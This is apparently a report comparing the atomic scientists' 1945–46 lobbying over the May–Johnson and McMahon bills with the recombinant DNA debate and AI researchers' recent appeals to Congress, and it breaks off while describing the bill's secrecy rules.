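# The atomic scientists' lobbying of 1945–46 as a precedent for AI researchers' legislative advocacy

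## Three campaigns by scientists

In 1945 and 1946, scientists who had built the atomic bomb lobbied the United States Congress over the law that would govern their invention. They opposed a bill the War Department had drafted, which Congress dropped, and backed a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Thirty years later, molecular biologists who had called for caution over a new way of combining genes urged Congress not to regulate it by law. Since 2023, AI researchers have signed open letters, testified and backed bills, and commentators have presented the two earlier campaigns to them as examples or warnings.

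These comparisons are now common in public debate. Kreitner (2026), in *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, observed that many people had compared the alarm over AI to the alarm over the bomb in the 1940s, when leading scientists said humanity had to place the weapon under an international alliance or risk destroying itself. A few weeks later Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked on public radio whether the leaders of AI could slow down as the gene scientists had. Fountain described the AI leaders' difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

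### The physicists

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help, to build a bomb powered by nuclear fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. In a large enough mass, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably in a fraction of a second. Two such bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

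Some of the builders had tried to influence the weapon's use before then. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had written to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein to urge an American programme, as Posner recalls in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* By 17 July 1945 Szilard and 68 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory were petitioning President Truman not to drop the bomb on Japan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The Chicago scientists also hoped to free science from official secrecy after the war and to avert an arms race, according to an essay on Portside that draws on *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), Alice Kimball Smith's history of their movement. In this report, "atomic scientists" means the project's scientists who became politically active after August 1945. In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists,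 soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (the Federation).

Congress had to act because the army's wartime authority over the project could not last indefinitely, and no statute settled who would own the plants, the materials and the secrets. Members had no precedent or party line to follow, and few understood the physics. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main question was whether the armed forces would keep control of the research, the weapons and any peaceful uses, or whether a civilian agency would take over. The atomic scientists wanted "civilian control", meaning that a commission of civilians would have authority over atomic energy. Many of them wanted "international control" even more, meaning that an international body would be in charge of dangerous atomic activities in every country, including their own.

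War Department lawyers wrote the May–Johnson bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the McMahon bill on 20 December, and an amended version of it became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

### The molecular biologists

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms and copying them in a living cell. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points, so a biologist can splice a gene into a carrier, such as a small ring of bacterial DNA. The biologist then puts the carrier into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides.

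The first alarm came from inside the field. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that a bacterium with a cancer gene might escape and spread among people. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), whose author directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the dispute. So biologists compared themselves with the atomic scientists from early on.

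Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that their result increased both the fear that bacteria able to copy animal genes might spread a disease and the commercial hope that they might manufacture drugs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974.

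By then the biologists had stopped some of their own work. Berg urged a voluntary halt in 1974, according to the magazine Distillations, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on terms for resuming. In 1976 the NIH issued safety guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, but companies spending their own money could ignore them.

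Congress took an interest partly because of that gap and partly because of the publicity. The biologists left Asilomar believing that they had calmed the public, but newspapers that had paid the subject little attention now ran scare headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Senator Edward Kennedy held a first hearing two months later. Some scientists and politicians doubted that molecular biologists should police themselves. By 1977 Congress was considering a House bill and a stricter Senate bill from Kennedy. The House bill, which Zimmerman described to a House subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to all public and private work for two years.

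### The AI researchers

The third group works in universities, nonprofit institutes and, above all, frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Each model is a vast set of numbers. During training on text, images and other data, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it.

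AI researchers' public warnings became an organised campaign in 2023, when they and tens of thousands of other people called for a temporary pause in AI development. An essay in Common Dreams compares this appeal to the warnings of the atomic age. The requests have since become more specific. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said AI was eroding the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of most people's reach (The Deep Dive, *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

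Three days after the employees' letter, Congress also heard from the consumer group Public Citizen, which pressed it to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The group's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) describes an industry that builds and deploys powerful systems without legally binding standards for safety, security or accountability.

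| Campaign | Dates | What existed before | What the scientists asked for | What became of the main bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | 1945–46 | Army control under the wartime Manhattan Project; no atomic energy statute | Civilian control, less secrecy, international control | The May–Johnson bill stalled; the McMahon bill, as amended, became law on 1 August 1946 |
| Molecular biologists | Pause in 1974; lobbying of Congress from 1977 | NIH guidelines, binding only on work that the NIH funded | First a pause and safety rules; later no federal statute, or one overriding stricter local rules | Neither the House bill nor Kennedy's Senate bill became law |
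| AI researchers | Since 2023 | No binding federal safety standards for frontier AI companies | A temporary pause; later, screening of DNA orders and the means to slow development | No single main bill; still no such standards at the end of July 2026 |

### How a bill moves through Congress

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it in identical words and the president signs it. Congress can also override a veto, but that did not happen in these cases. Most bills fail long before a final vote, usually in committee.

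After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee that deals with the subject. The committee's chairman largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing, how soon and with which witnesses. Andrew May chaired the House committee that received the May–Johnson bill, and he opened hearings six days after introducing it. Scientists can speak on the record at hearings. At its session of 17 March, the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) took up three recombinant DNA bills together and called the director of the NIH as its first witness. The committee can then amend the bill by changing, adding or striking out passages before it votes on sending the text to the full chamber, where members may amend it again. An amendment can settle a detail such as a commissioner's term of office, or alter a bill so much that its first supporters no longer want it.

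A single senator can cause long delays. The Senate handles much of its routine business by unanimous consent, which lets it skip slower formal steps as long as nobody objects. If a senator objects, the leadership must either spend days on those steps or turn to something else. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the May–Johnson bill in the Senate in October 1945. Delay helps a bill's opponents because news or a rival bill may change members' minds, and every pending bill dies when the two-year Congress ends.

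If the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they can appoint a conference committee, where members of both negotiate a single text for a final vote in each chamber. The 1946 Act needed such a compromise. The Senate passed the McMahon bill on 1 June, the House passed its own version by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and both agreed on a common text six days later.

The last term is pre-emption, a clause by which a federal law overrides state or local rules on the same subject. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried to halt recombinant DNA work at Harvard, and early in 1977 it let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, as Time reported. A federal law with strong pre-emption would have overridden the city's extra requirements, while a law without it would have set a minimum that Cambridge could exceed. The House bill had a strong override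 clause, according to a 1978 article in The Harvard Crimson, and Kennedy's did not, because he supported the right of local governments to be stricter. Pre-emption can therefore determine whether a federal bill adds to the rules a laboratory or company must follow or protects it from stricter local ones.

### Three kinds of success

Asking whether a campaign "worked" runs together three results that need separate answers.

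**Stopping a bill** is the easiest outcome to achieve. Its opponents have to block it at only one stage of the legislative process, and they need not agree on a replacement.

**Shaping the text of a law** takes more, because the scientists need allies who will put their wording into a bill, and that wording then has to survive the committees, both chambers and any conference between them. A group may also get the clause it cared about but lose another it had barely noticed.

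**Achieving the aim behind a law** depends on much that legislatures don't control. On 13 November 1945, atomic scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the project's main sites, called for "international control with teeth in it", placed above national sovereignty, in a statement that the magazine Inkstick reprints. Congress could help or hinder such control, but could not create it without the consent of other governments, above all the Soviet Union's. The AI employees who want the means to slow development face a similar limit if their companies' foreign rivals continue. The molecular biologists' aim was easier to achieve. If it was to keep doing research under the NIH guidelines, stopping the bills achieved most of it.

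Writers disagree about whether the atomic scientists succeeded largely because some see a victory in the fate of the May–Johnson bill and others see a defeat in the arms race that followed.

### Four views of the precedent

The most hopeful view is that the atomic scientists are an example to follow, because they understood a dangerous technology, organised, went to Congress and got a better law than the government had proposed. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Our History*, calls itself "instrumental" in the passage of the McMahon Act. In the AI debate, Berger (2026), in *Who should hold the keys?*, relays the argument that private companies also did much of the work of building atomic technology, but under federal control, and that the United States still led the world.

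A second group of critics accepts that the scientists influenced the law but thinks they won too little. The 1946 Act put civilians in charge of atomic energy, but it also imposed sweeping secrecy, and the international control that many of the scientists wanted most was never established.

Others hold that scientists lobby mainly for their own freedom, whatever they say about public safety. Fredrickson admired what the biologists did at Asilomar but treated their shared belief in scientific autonomy as the central theme of the recombinant DNA controversy. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, applies Benjamin Wilson's harsher history to today's AI warnings. Wilson describes Cold War experts who campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private.

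The remaining view is that AI differs too much from atomic energy for the comparison to be useful. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear analogy "ubiquitous" and argues that it is misdirecting AI policy, though Gibbons grants that it rightly highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, had earlier challenged calls for a crash programme to build AI. Both pieces are mainly about the weapons and the wartime project. Whether their objections also apply to the later lobbying depends on what the atomic scientists did in Washington.

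## An example to follow: how the atomic scientists stopped the War Department's bill

The hopeful view of the precedent rests on what happened over about seven months. At the start of October 1945 the War Department had a bill, the president's endorsement and a committee chairman willing to hurry it through the House. By the end of December the bill had almost no chance of passing, and by the following April a Senate committee had nearly finished a rival bill that the atomic scientists had helped to shape, though few of them had ever tried to influence a law before.

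For two months after Hiroshima, the atomic scientists kept quiet in public. Szilard wrote that December that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve", and *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) traces the request to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. In private, they were forming associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Members agreed that there was no lasting secret to protect, because physicists in other countries could rediscover whatever the Americans had found. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), they also argued that there was no effective defence against the bomb and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

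The Chicago group already knew that raising such matters through official channels achieved little. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck had argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. The Secretary of War then asked four senior physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer (who directed Los Alamos), Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, whether a demonstration of the bomb could replace an attack on a city. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The four were still advising the government when the May–Johnson bill appeared, and many younger scientists no longer trusted them to speak for the laboratories.

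### The bill as its authors saw it

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, had proposed a law on atomic energy in 1944. According to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*, two lawyers working for the War Department, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, revised these plans and turned them into a bill the following summer. They modelled the new agency on the Manhattan Project. Their first draft gave it nine commissioners, four of them military officers. They wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, so they gave the commissioners indefinite terms and limited the president's power to remove them.

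In the version that reached Congress, the commissioners would work part-time, while a full-time administrator and a deputy, either of whom could be a serving officer, ran the agency day to day. The commission would take custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would also have authority over research on any scale that split atoms or turned one element into another. This could have included even small university experiments, although the bill also instructed the commission to encourage research in universities and hospitals.

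Groves, Bush and Conant told the House Military Affairs Committee that the commission needed these sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They also had reason to hurry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) reports that employment at the project's sites had fallen steeply since the end of the war, and that many officials expected the hurriedly built plants to close. Until Congress created a permanent owner for the plants, nobody could promise the remaining staff that their jobs would last. Oppenheimer added that physicists needed a law so that they could get back to work, and that American diplomats needed one as a basis for international negotiations.

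The bill's secrecy clauses were harsh. The commission could write its own security regulations, and breaking them would be a crime, so a scientist could not tell from the bill what he would be forbidden to say. Accounts of the penalties differ. Drueding, relying on Smith's history, gives a maximum of ten years in prison and $100,000 for breaking any regulation, and thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the country. The Atomic Archive also gives ten years and $100,000. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* agrees on the fine but gives five years, and some histories put the fine at only $10,000. The $100,000 figure has more support and was many years' pay for a young physicist.

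The atomic scientists were most alarmed that the bill made no allowance for a future agreement on international control and had little on peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association said that a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country. The scientists thought an arms race was the main danger, so they preferred a delay to a domestic law that looked like preparation for one.

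### Why the physicists divided

Szilard brought copies of the bill to the Chicago laboratory around 9 October, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, described the meeting in a letter to William Higinbotham, chairman of the Los Alamos association. The Chicago scientists expected an army man as administrator and a navy man as deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy with other work to check either one. Anderson wrote that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi was shaken, and he guessed that the four had endorsed the bill without ever being allowed to read it.

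The Chicago scientists read more into the bill than it contained. It allowed military officers to hold the top posts but did not require it, and Drueding, who sympathises with the movement, concedes that the bill was not an open attempt to impose military control. Senator McMahon later described the dispute as civilians against soldiers, although the May–Johnson bill also provided for a commission that civilians could run.

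On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release. It called for quick action and described the bill as the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton did not sign it. Many of the younger scientists, who were then drafting their objections to the bill, took the telegram as an affront. Within days Oppenheimer sounded less certain, telling a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but that a wise commission could do almost anything under it.

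His remark was about the main point of disagreement. The senior physicists had worked with generals and cabinet officers throughout the war, so they expected the government to appoint sensible people and were content to leave them free to act. The bill's opponents wanted a text that would restrain whoever held the job. A physicist could accept the bill and still dislike secrecy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Fermi as warning that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free of control.

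Wartime experience also helps explain who opposed the bill. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the army had allowed scientists to discuss only their own part of the work. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that anyone with scientific clearance be free to talk to anyone else who had it. The Los Alamos scientists therefore had fewer grievances and trusted their director more. When he told them that he was improving the bill from the inside and that a public protest would do harm, they held back for a time.

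Historians of the movement disagree about how far Oppenheimer helped it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Smith remembered him as a discreet private adviser to the young men who ran the Washington organisation, who felt his duties to the government kept him from joining openly. Drueding finds this too kind. She points out that Oppenheimer organised the telegram, rebuked the scientists before Congress for distrusting the military, and kept telephoning Los Alamos to calm the protesters. Both accounts can be true, because he shared the movement's fear of an arms race but disagreed with its members over who should deal with Congress. In a speech on 2 November, reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he spoke to the Los Alamos association as a "fellow worrier".

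Compton disagreed about this too, though he disliked the bill's security provisions and said so in testimony. He advised scientists who spoke on political questions to make clear that they did so as citizens. In private he complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by telling congressmen their views. About two hundred people at Californian universities and research institutions, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter in favour of the bill as "private citizens". The movement's leaders ignored the distinction and believed that knowing how the bomb worked obliged them to advise on what to do about it.

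### From the laboratories to Washington

Representative May's committee held a one-day hearing on 9 October, with testimony from Groves, Bush, Conant and Secretary of War Robert Patterson, but none from the bill's opponents. Szilard, Nobel-winning chemist Harold Urey and physicist Edward Condon called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum, and Szilard went to Washington with others to meet a group of representatives.

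By 15 October several scientists were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. They had little trouble getting appointments. Von Hippel writes that members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet the articulate young people who had built the bomb. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California took up their demand for a longer debate, arguing that the American people had to know more before their representatives acted.

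May gave way and held a second hearing. The catalogue entry for the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings* (1945) lists only 9 and 18 October, so the protest doubled the days of public testimony on the original bill. On the second day Szilard and Anderson said that the bill would keep young scientists out of atomic research. Szilard also presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, which made a shrewder argument. Because the commission would both make policy and decide what was secret, it could use its security rules to hide decisions that the public might want to criticise. Compton regretted that the drafters had written so little about the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer again urged quick passage, but now with an amendment to keep the commission from holding up research.

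The press carried this testimony to a far larger audience. Time described a "parade of scientists" who objected to the security provisions, and reported that Urey favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Time's *The Atomic Age*, from the same weeks, reported that the scientists "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men", and that some spoke of breaking the army's security regulations to force a showdown. The associations were also asking supporters to write to Congress. Sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders telegraphed their opposition on 23 October, and fifty scientists in San Diego wrote to their congressmen on 5 November.

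May's House Military Affairs Committee responded by rewriting the bill in the week of 22 October, narrowing the commission's powers and softening the security provisions. Its report on the new version, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), included minority views, which shows that the committee was divided. The concessions did not satisfy the scientists, who kept up their visits, telephone calls and letters through November.

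By then they had a national organisation. Representatives of every major Manhattan Project laboratory had reached Washington by 31 October to found the Federation. Of the 23 delegates at its office in November, only six were 35 or older, and most were between 29 and 32. Apart from Urey, Condon and a few others, the famous scientists were absent. Volunteers did most of the office's work, and the National WWII Museum says it had one paid secretary. Much of the Federation's strength lay in the laboratories. In a March 1946 article digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, a member of the Los Alamos association says that its executive committee met daily and that its weekly general meetings usually drew more than five hundred people. The association sent members to Washington to present its views and report back on Congress, and it referred technical questions to committees of specialists.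 Radar scientists, for example, concluded that an adequate defence against atomic bombs was unlikely.

In late January 1946 the Federation's witness before the Senate, the biochemist Harrison Davies, said it had the support of more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers and thousands of other scientists. They were a large share of a small profession but few voters. To reach the public, the Federation worked through organisations that already had members all over the country. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all backed civilian control. An Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy brought supporters of legislation together. The National Committee on Atomic Information passed the scientists' material to civic, religious, labour and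 women's groups, which could explain the issue at meetings and ask members to write to Congress.

Such a broad alliance attracted suspicion, and the FBI believed that the National Committee had communist connections. Higinbotham, who by then ran the Federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop to brief them on the committee's activities, according to *Notes for Chapter Nine*, part of the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's builders. He and a few colleagues hoped that quiet cooperation would keep suspicion away from the scientists.

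### A new committee and a rival bill

While the House was holding its hearings, Senator Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, was blocking the bill in the Senate. He wanted a joint committee to study atomic energy first. That attempt failed, but McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, persuaded the Senate to set up its own special committee and became its chairman. The resolution passed on 22 October and assigned eleven senators to make a "full, complete, and continuing study" of atomic energy, according to the American Institute of Physics.

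This procedural change was probably the scientists' greatest stroke of luck. In the Senate, it moved atomic energy legislation from the Military Affairs Committee, whose members had long dealt with the War Department, to a committee chaired by McMahon, who needed expert help and was glad to get it from the scientists. But in the House, May's committee kept jurisdiction, and the McMahon bill had to go through that committee the following June. McMahon's own committee also included senators who were not his allies, among them Vandenberg and Edwin Johnson, the co-sponsor of the bill the scientists were fighting.

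Condon became the committee's scientific adviser. He and his colleagues believed senators could write a sensible law once they understood the basic physics, so they offered a course that Drueding calls "physics for senators". The course also had a political purpose. A senator who believed that the bomb depended on a single secret formula would want the army to guard it. If he learned that the science was common knowledge and the difficulty lay in the engineering, he might doubt that heavy penalties for talking about nuclear research would protect the country for long. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) began its public hearings on 27 November, with scientists as the main witnesses. Some members still told them they had no business discussing policy because they were scientists, not senators.

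President Truman had meanwhile changed his mind. In October he had asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly. John Snyder, who ran the White House office managing the return to a peacetime economy, then sent him an analysis in which he objected that the bill neglected peaceful research and argued that a good law would draw on scientific expertise. The administration began to withdraw its support in early November. The Senate had already created its special committee by then, although the National WWII Museum writes that Truman's change of heart prompted it. By December opposition in the Senate was so strong that the leadership did not bring the bill up for discussion.

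McMahon introduced his alternative on 20 December. Accounts differ on who wrote it. Histories usually name James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers from Snyder's office, and the American Institute of Physics' *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* lists drafts of atomic energy legislation in the collection. Drueding credits an unnamed young assistant to the committee's counsel, while others credit the Senate Military Affairs Committee. The scientists' influence is clearer. The Chicago association had enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, who could turn its complaints into legal argument, and The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the original McMahon bill as representing the views of the project's scientists.

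The two bills compare as follows.

| Subject | May–Johnson bill, as introduced | McMahon bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time | Five, full-time and civilian |
| Daily management | Administrator and deputy, who could be officers | The commission itself, answerable to the president |
| Information | Commission could ban release at the source | Commission controlled release but also had to spread information |
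| Penalties | New and severe | No heavier than those in the existing Espionage Act |
| International agreements | No provision | Would override the law |
| Peaceful uses | Little mention | Equal mention with military uses |

The McMahon bill made the commission the only producer of fissionable uranium and plutonium, and required common licensing of atomic devices and processes so that no company could monopolise them. The scientists accepted a powerful government agency as long as civilians ran it and had to account for their actions, which the bill required them to do in quarterly reports.

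Groves disliked nearly everything that pleased the scientists. According to the Atomic Archive, he thought the security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he objected to leaving finished weapons in civilian custody. His critics tended to overlook his practical argument that part-time posts might attract more eminent people, who would not give up their careers for a full-time job.

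Hearings on the McMahon bill opened on 22 January 1946 and at first went well for the scientists. The only serious opponent was James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who objected that the bill provided no formal link between the commission and the armed forces. In a letter of 1 February (Truman Library, 1946), Truman praised McMahon's hearings as thorough and impartial and backed a civilian commission, and the story made front pages across the country. Two weeks later even Secretary Patterson, whose department had sponsored the May–Johnson bill, testified for civilian control, though without enthusiasm.

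### The fight over the Vandenberg amendment

On 16 February news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on suspicion of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. Stalin had given a belligerent speech a week earlier, and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech followed on 5 March. Letters to Congress supporting the McMahon bill dwindled to a trickle almost overnight. Groves publicly blamed Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks about the bomb. The scientists' expertise, until then their chief asset, now gave their opponents a reason to treat them as a security risk.

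Groves also persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment that would attach a military liaison board to the commission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Vandenberg submitted it on 12 March. The commission would have to consult the board on every matter that the board itself "deems to relate to the common defense and security", and the board could inform itself about every matter before the commission.

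The scientists accepted liaison, and Davies had told the Senate in January that communication with the armed forces was plainly necessary. But they objected to how Vandenberg had defined the board's reach. A board that decides for itself what counts as defence can claim an interest in any reactor, laboratory or shipment of uranium, and this one would learn of them through its access to all the commission's business. Officers would hold no seats on the commission, yet civilians could do little without them. The associations replied that military control went against American constitutional tradition, and that heavier secrecy would slow research and so weaken national security.

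Public protest helped make the amendment a national issue, but a private negotiation settled it. Thorfin Hogness, a chemist at the University of Chicago, travelled to Washington on 19 March. Through his contacts with McMahon and Condon he obtained a meeting with General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's Chief of Staff, who favoured limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness reworded the amendment with Vandenberg. The new version made the board answerable to the secretaries of war and the navy and confined it to military applications of atomic energy. It gave the board a right to be kept "fully informed" instead of the right to acquaint itself with everything.

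The special committee accepted the new wording on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. The resulting liaison committee could make recommendations but had no final authority. None of the scientists' associations formally approved the compromise, and some members thought Hogness could have won more if he had asked. But the associations chose not to fight it, and civilian control survived the worst two months of the campaign. The special committee spent the rest of April tightening the bill's secrecy clauses, where the scientists fared much worse.

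### The lesson people have drawn

Praise for the campaign had begun by 1948, when a legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum wrote that the scientists had been "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation". The quotation evidently comes from Miller's *A Law Is Passed* (1948), an article in the University of Chicago's law review. Miller contrasted the young, energetic scientists, sure of their subject, with tired and uncertain legislators. He had seen the process up close and shared in the scientists' victory, so he is a valuable witness but hardly a neutral one.

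The museum similarly concludes that the military won concessions but the scientists succeeded in their broader mission. The Federation of American Scientists' own history credits its founders with the law, and also with helping to create the National Science Foundation and influencing the American position on international control at the United Nations. It says the Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. The Federation has obvious reasons to tell its origins this way, but outside accounts support the narrower claim that the scientists led the opposition to the May–Johnson bill. The Atomic Archive, for instance, reports that organised scientific opposition slowed the bill while Vandenberg held it up in the Senate.

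Drueding concludes from the example that a politically active scientific community can offer lawmakers a wider range of insight than a handful of official representatives. Governments usually hear from a few appointed advisers, and in October 1945 the most distinguished of these endorsed a bill that many of their colleagues thought dangerous. If Congress had listened only to them, it would have heard almost no technical objections. Her evidence supports this conclusion, because the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had lived under the strictest secrecy, noticed problems in the bill that its eminent supporters had overlooked.

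von Hippel, a physicist who has himself worked on arms control for decades, offers the most careful version of the encouraging reading. He calls the outcome of 1945 a success, then adds that the scientists' influence soon faded as the public lost interest and they went back to research and teaching. From this and several later cases he infers that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy when the public was paying attention.

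His best illustration comes from the late 1960s, when the US government planned to base nuclear-armed interceptor missiles in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. President Johnson had gone ahead even though the government's own science advisers had argued that an enemy could easily defeat the system. Suburban residents then protested against having nuclear warheads nearby. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other tricks could fool the interceptors' radar. Members of Congress now faced angry voters and had a technical argument they could follow. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only on the vice-president's casting vote, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that severely limited such defences.

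The same combination existed in 1945. The public was frightened and curious, national organisations could get people to write letters, and the scientists supplied reasons that legislators could not have worked out for themselves. On von Hippel's account, then, experts have influence mainly while other people are already demanding action, which also limits how long that influence lasts. The atomic scientists did their most effective work between October 1945 and February 1946. When the spy arrests changed the public mood, they went from improving a bill to defending it.

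The argument that Berger relays in the AI debate of 2026 draws a different lesson from the same period and makes a case for federal control. Either bill would have provided that control, since both the May–Johnson bill and the McMahon bill would have created a federal commission with sweeping powers over materials, plants and patents. The atomic scientists were fighting over how to build that commission, and above all over whether outsiders could find out what it was doing.

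## A limited victory: what the 1946 Act said

The atomic scientists wanted civilian control because they expected civilians to let physicists publish their work and talk to foreign colleagues, to take peaceful uses seriously, and to avoid giving other countries the impression that America was preparing for atomic war. Critics who call the campaign a limited victory point out that the 1946 Act created a civilian commission but required it to do much of what the scientists had feared the army would do.

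The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* begins with a promise to use atomic energy for public welfare, a higher standard of living, free competition and world peace, but it ranks all of these below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The Atomic Energy Commission could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Except in emergencies, it could not employ anyone until the FBI had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". A court could impose the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. The McMahon bill of December 1945, which the scientists had supported, did not rank security above everything, required no FBI investigations and contained no death penalty of its own.

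### Three texts side by side

The table compares the bill that the scientists defeated, the bill they first supported and the law that Truman signed.

| Subject | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, with indefinite terms | Five, full-time and civilian | Five, full-time; staggered five-year terms after the first two years |
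| Military's role | Officers could hold the top posts | No formal link with the armed forces | An officer ran the weapons division; a liaison committee could take disputes up to the president |
| Secrecy | Commission wrote its own security rules | Basic science free; commission could restrict related technical information | Restricted Data secret unless the commission released it |
| Maximum penalties | By most accounts, ten years and $100,000 for breaking a security rule, more with intent to harm the country | Those of the Espionage Act | Ten years and $10,000 for disclosure with reason to expect harm; death or life imprisonment with intent to injure the country |
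| Background checks | Left to the commission | No FBI requirement | FBI investigation of commission staff and of anyone a contractor or licensee let see Restricted Data |
| Patents | Commission took custody of them | Patents on using fissionable material went to the commission, with compensation | None for making fissionable material or weapons; compulsory licensing for other uses |
| Fissionable material | Commission control | Government monopoly | Government ownership, with small amounts distributed for research |

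On materials and patents, the scientists got roughly what they had supported. Truman argued in a February 1946 letter to McMahon, published by the Truman Library, that the drawbacks of a government monopoly on fissionable materials were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce them. Under the final law, only the commission could own plutonium or enriched uranium, but it had to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a bomb. An inventor who found a better way of making either material had sixty days to report it and could apply for an award, but could not get a patent.

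Other gains survived. A later treaty, or an international agreement that Congress approved, would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. Nine civilians would advise the commission on science. When the commission paid for outside research, its contracts could not forbid publication unless a law already did. The scientists lost most on secrecy, where the December bill had been most generous to them.

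### How the bill changed

The December bill set different rules for basic science and technical information. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, quotes the bill's rule that basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated". The commission could restrict "related technical information", but only within the meaning of the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against passing defence secrets.

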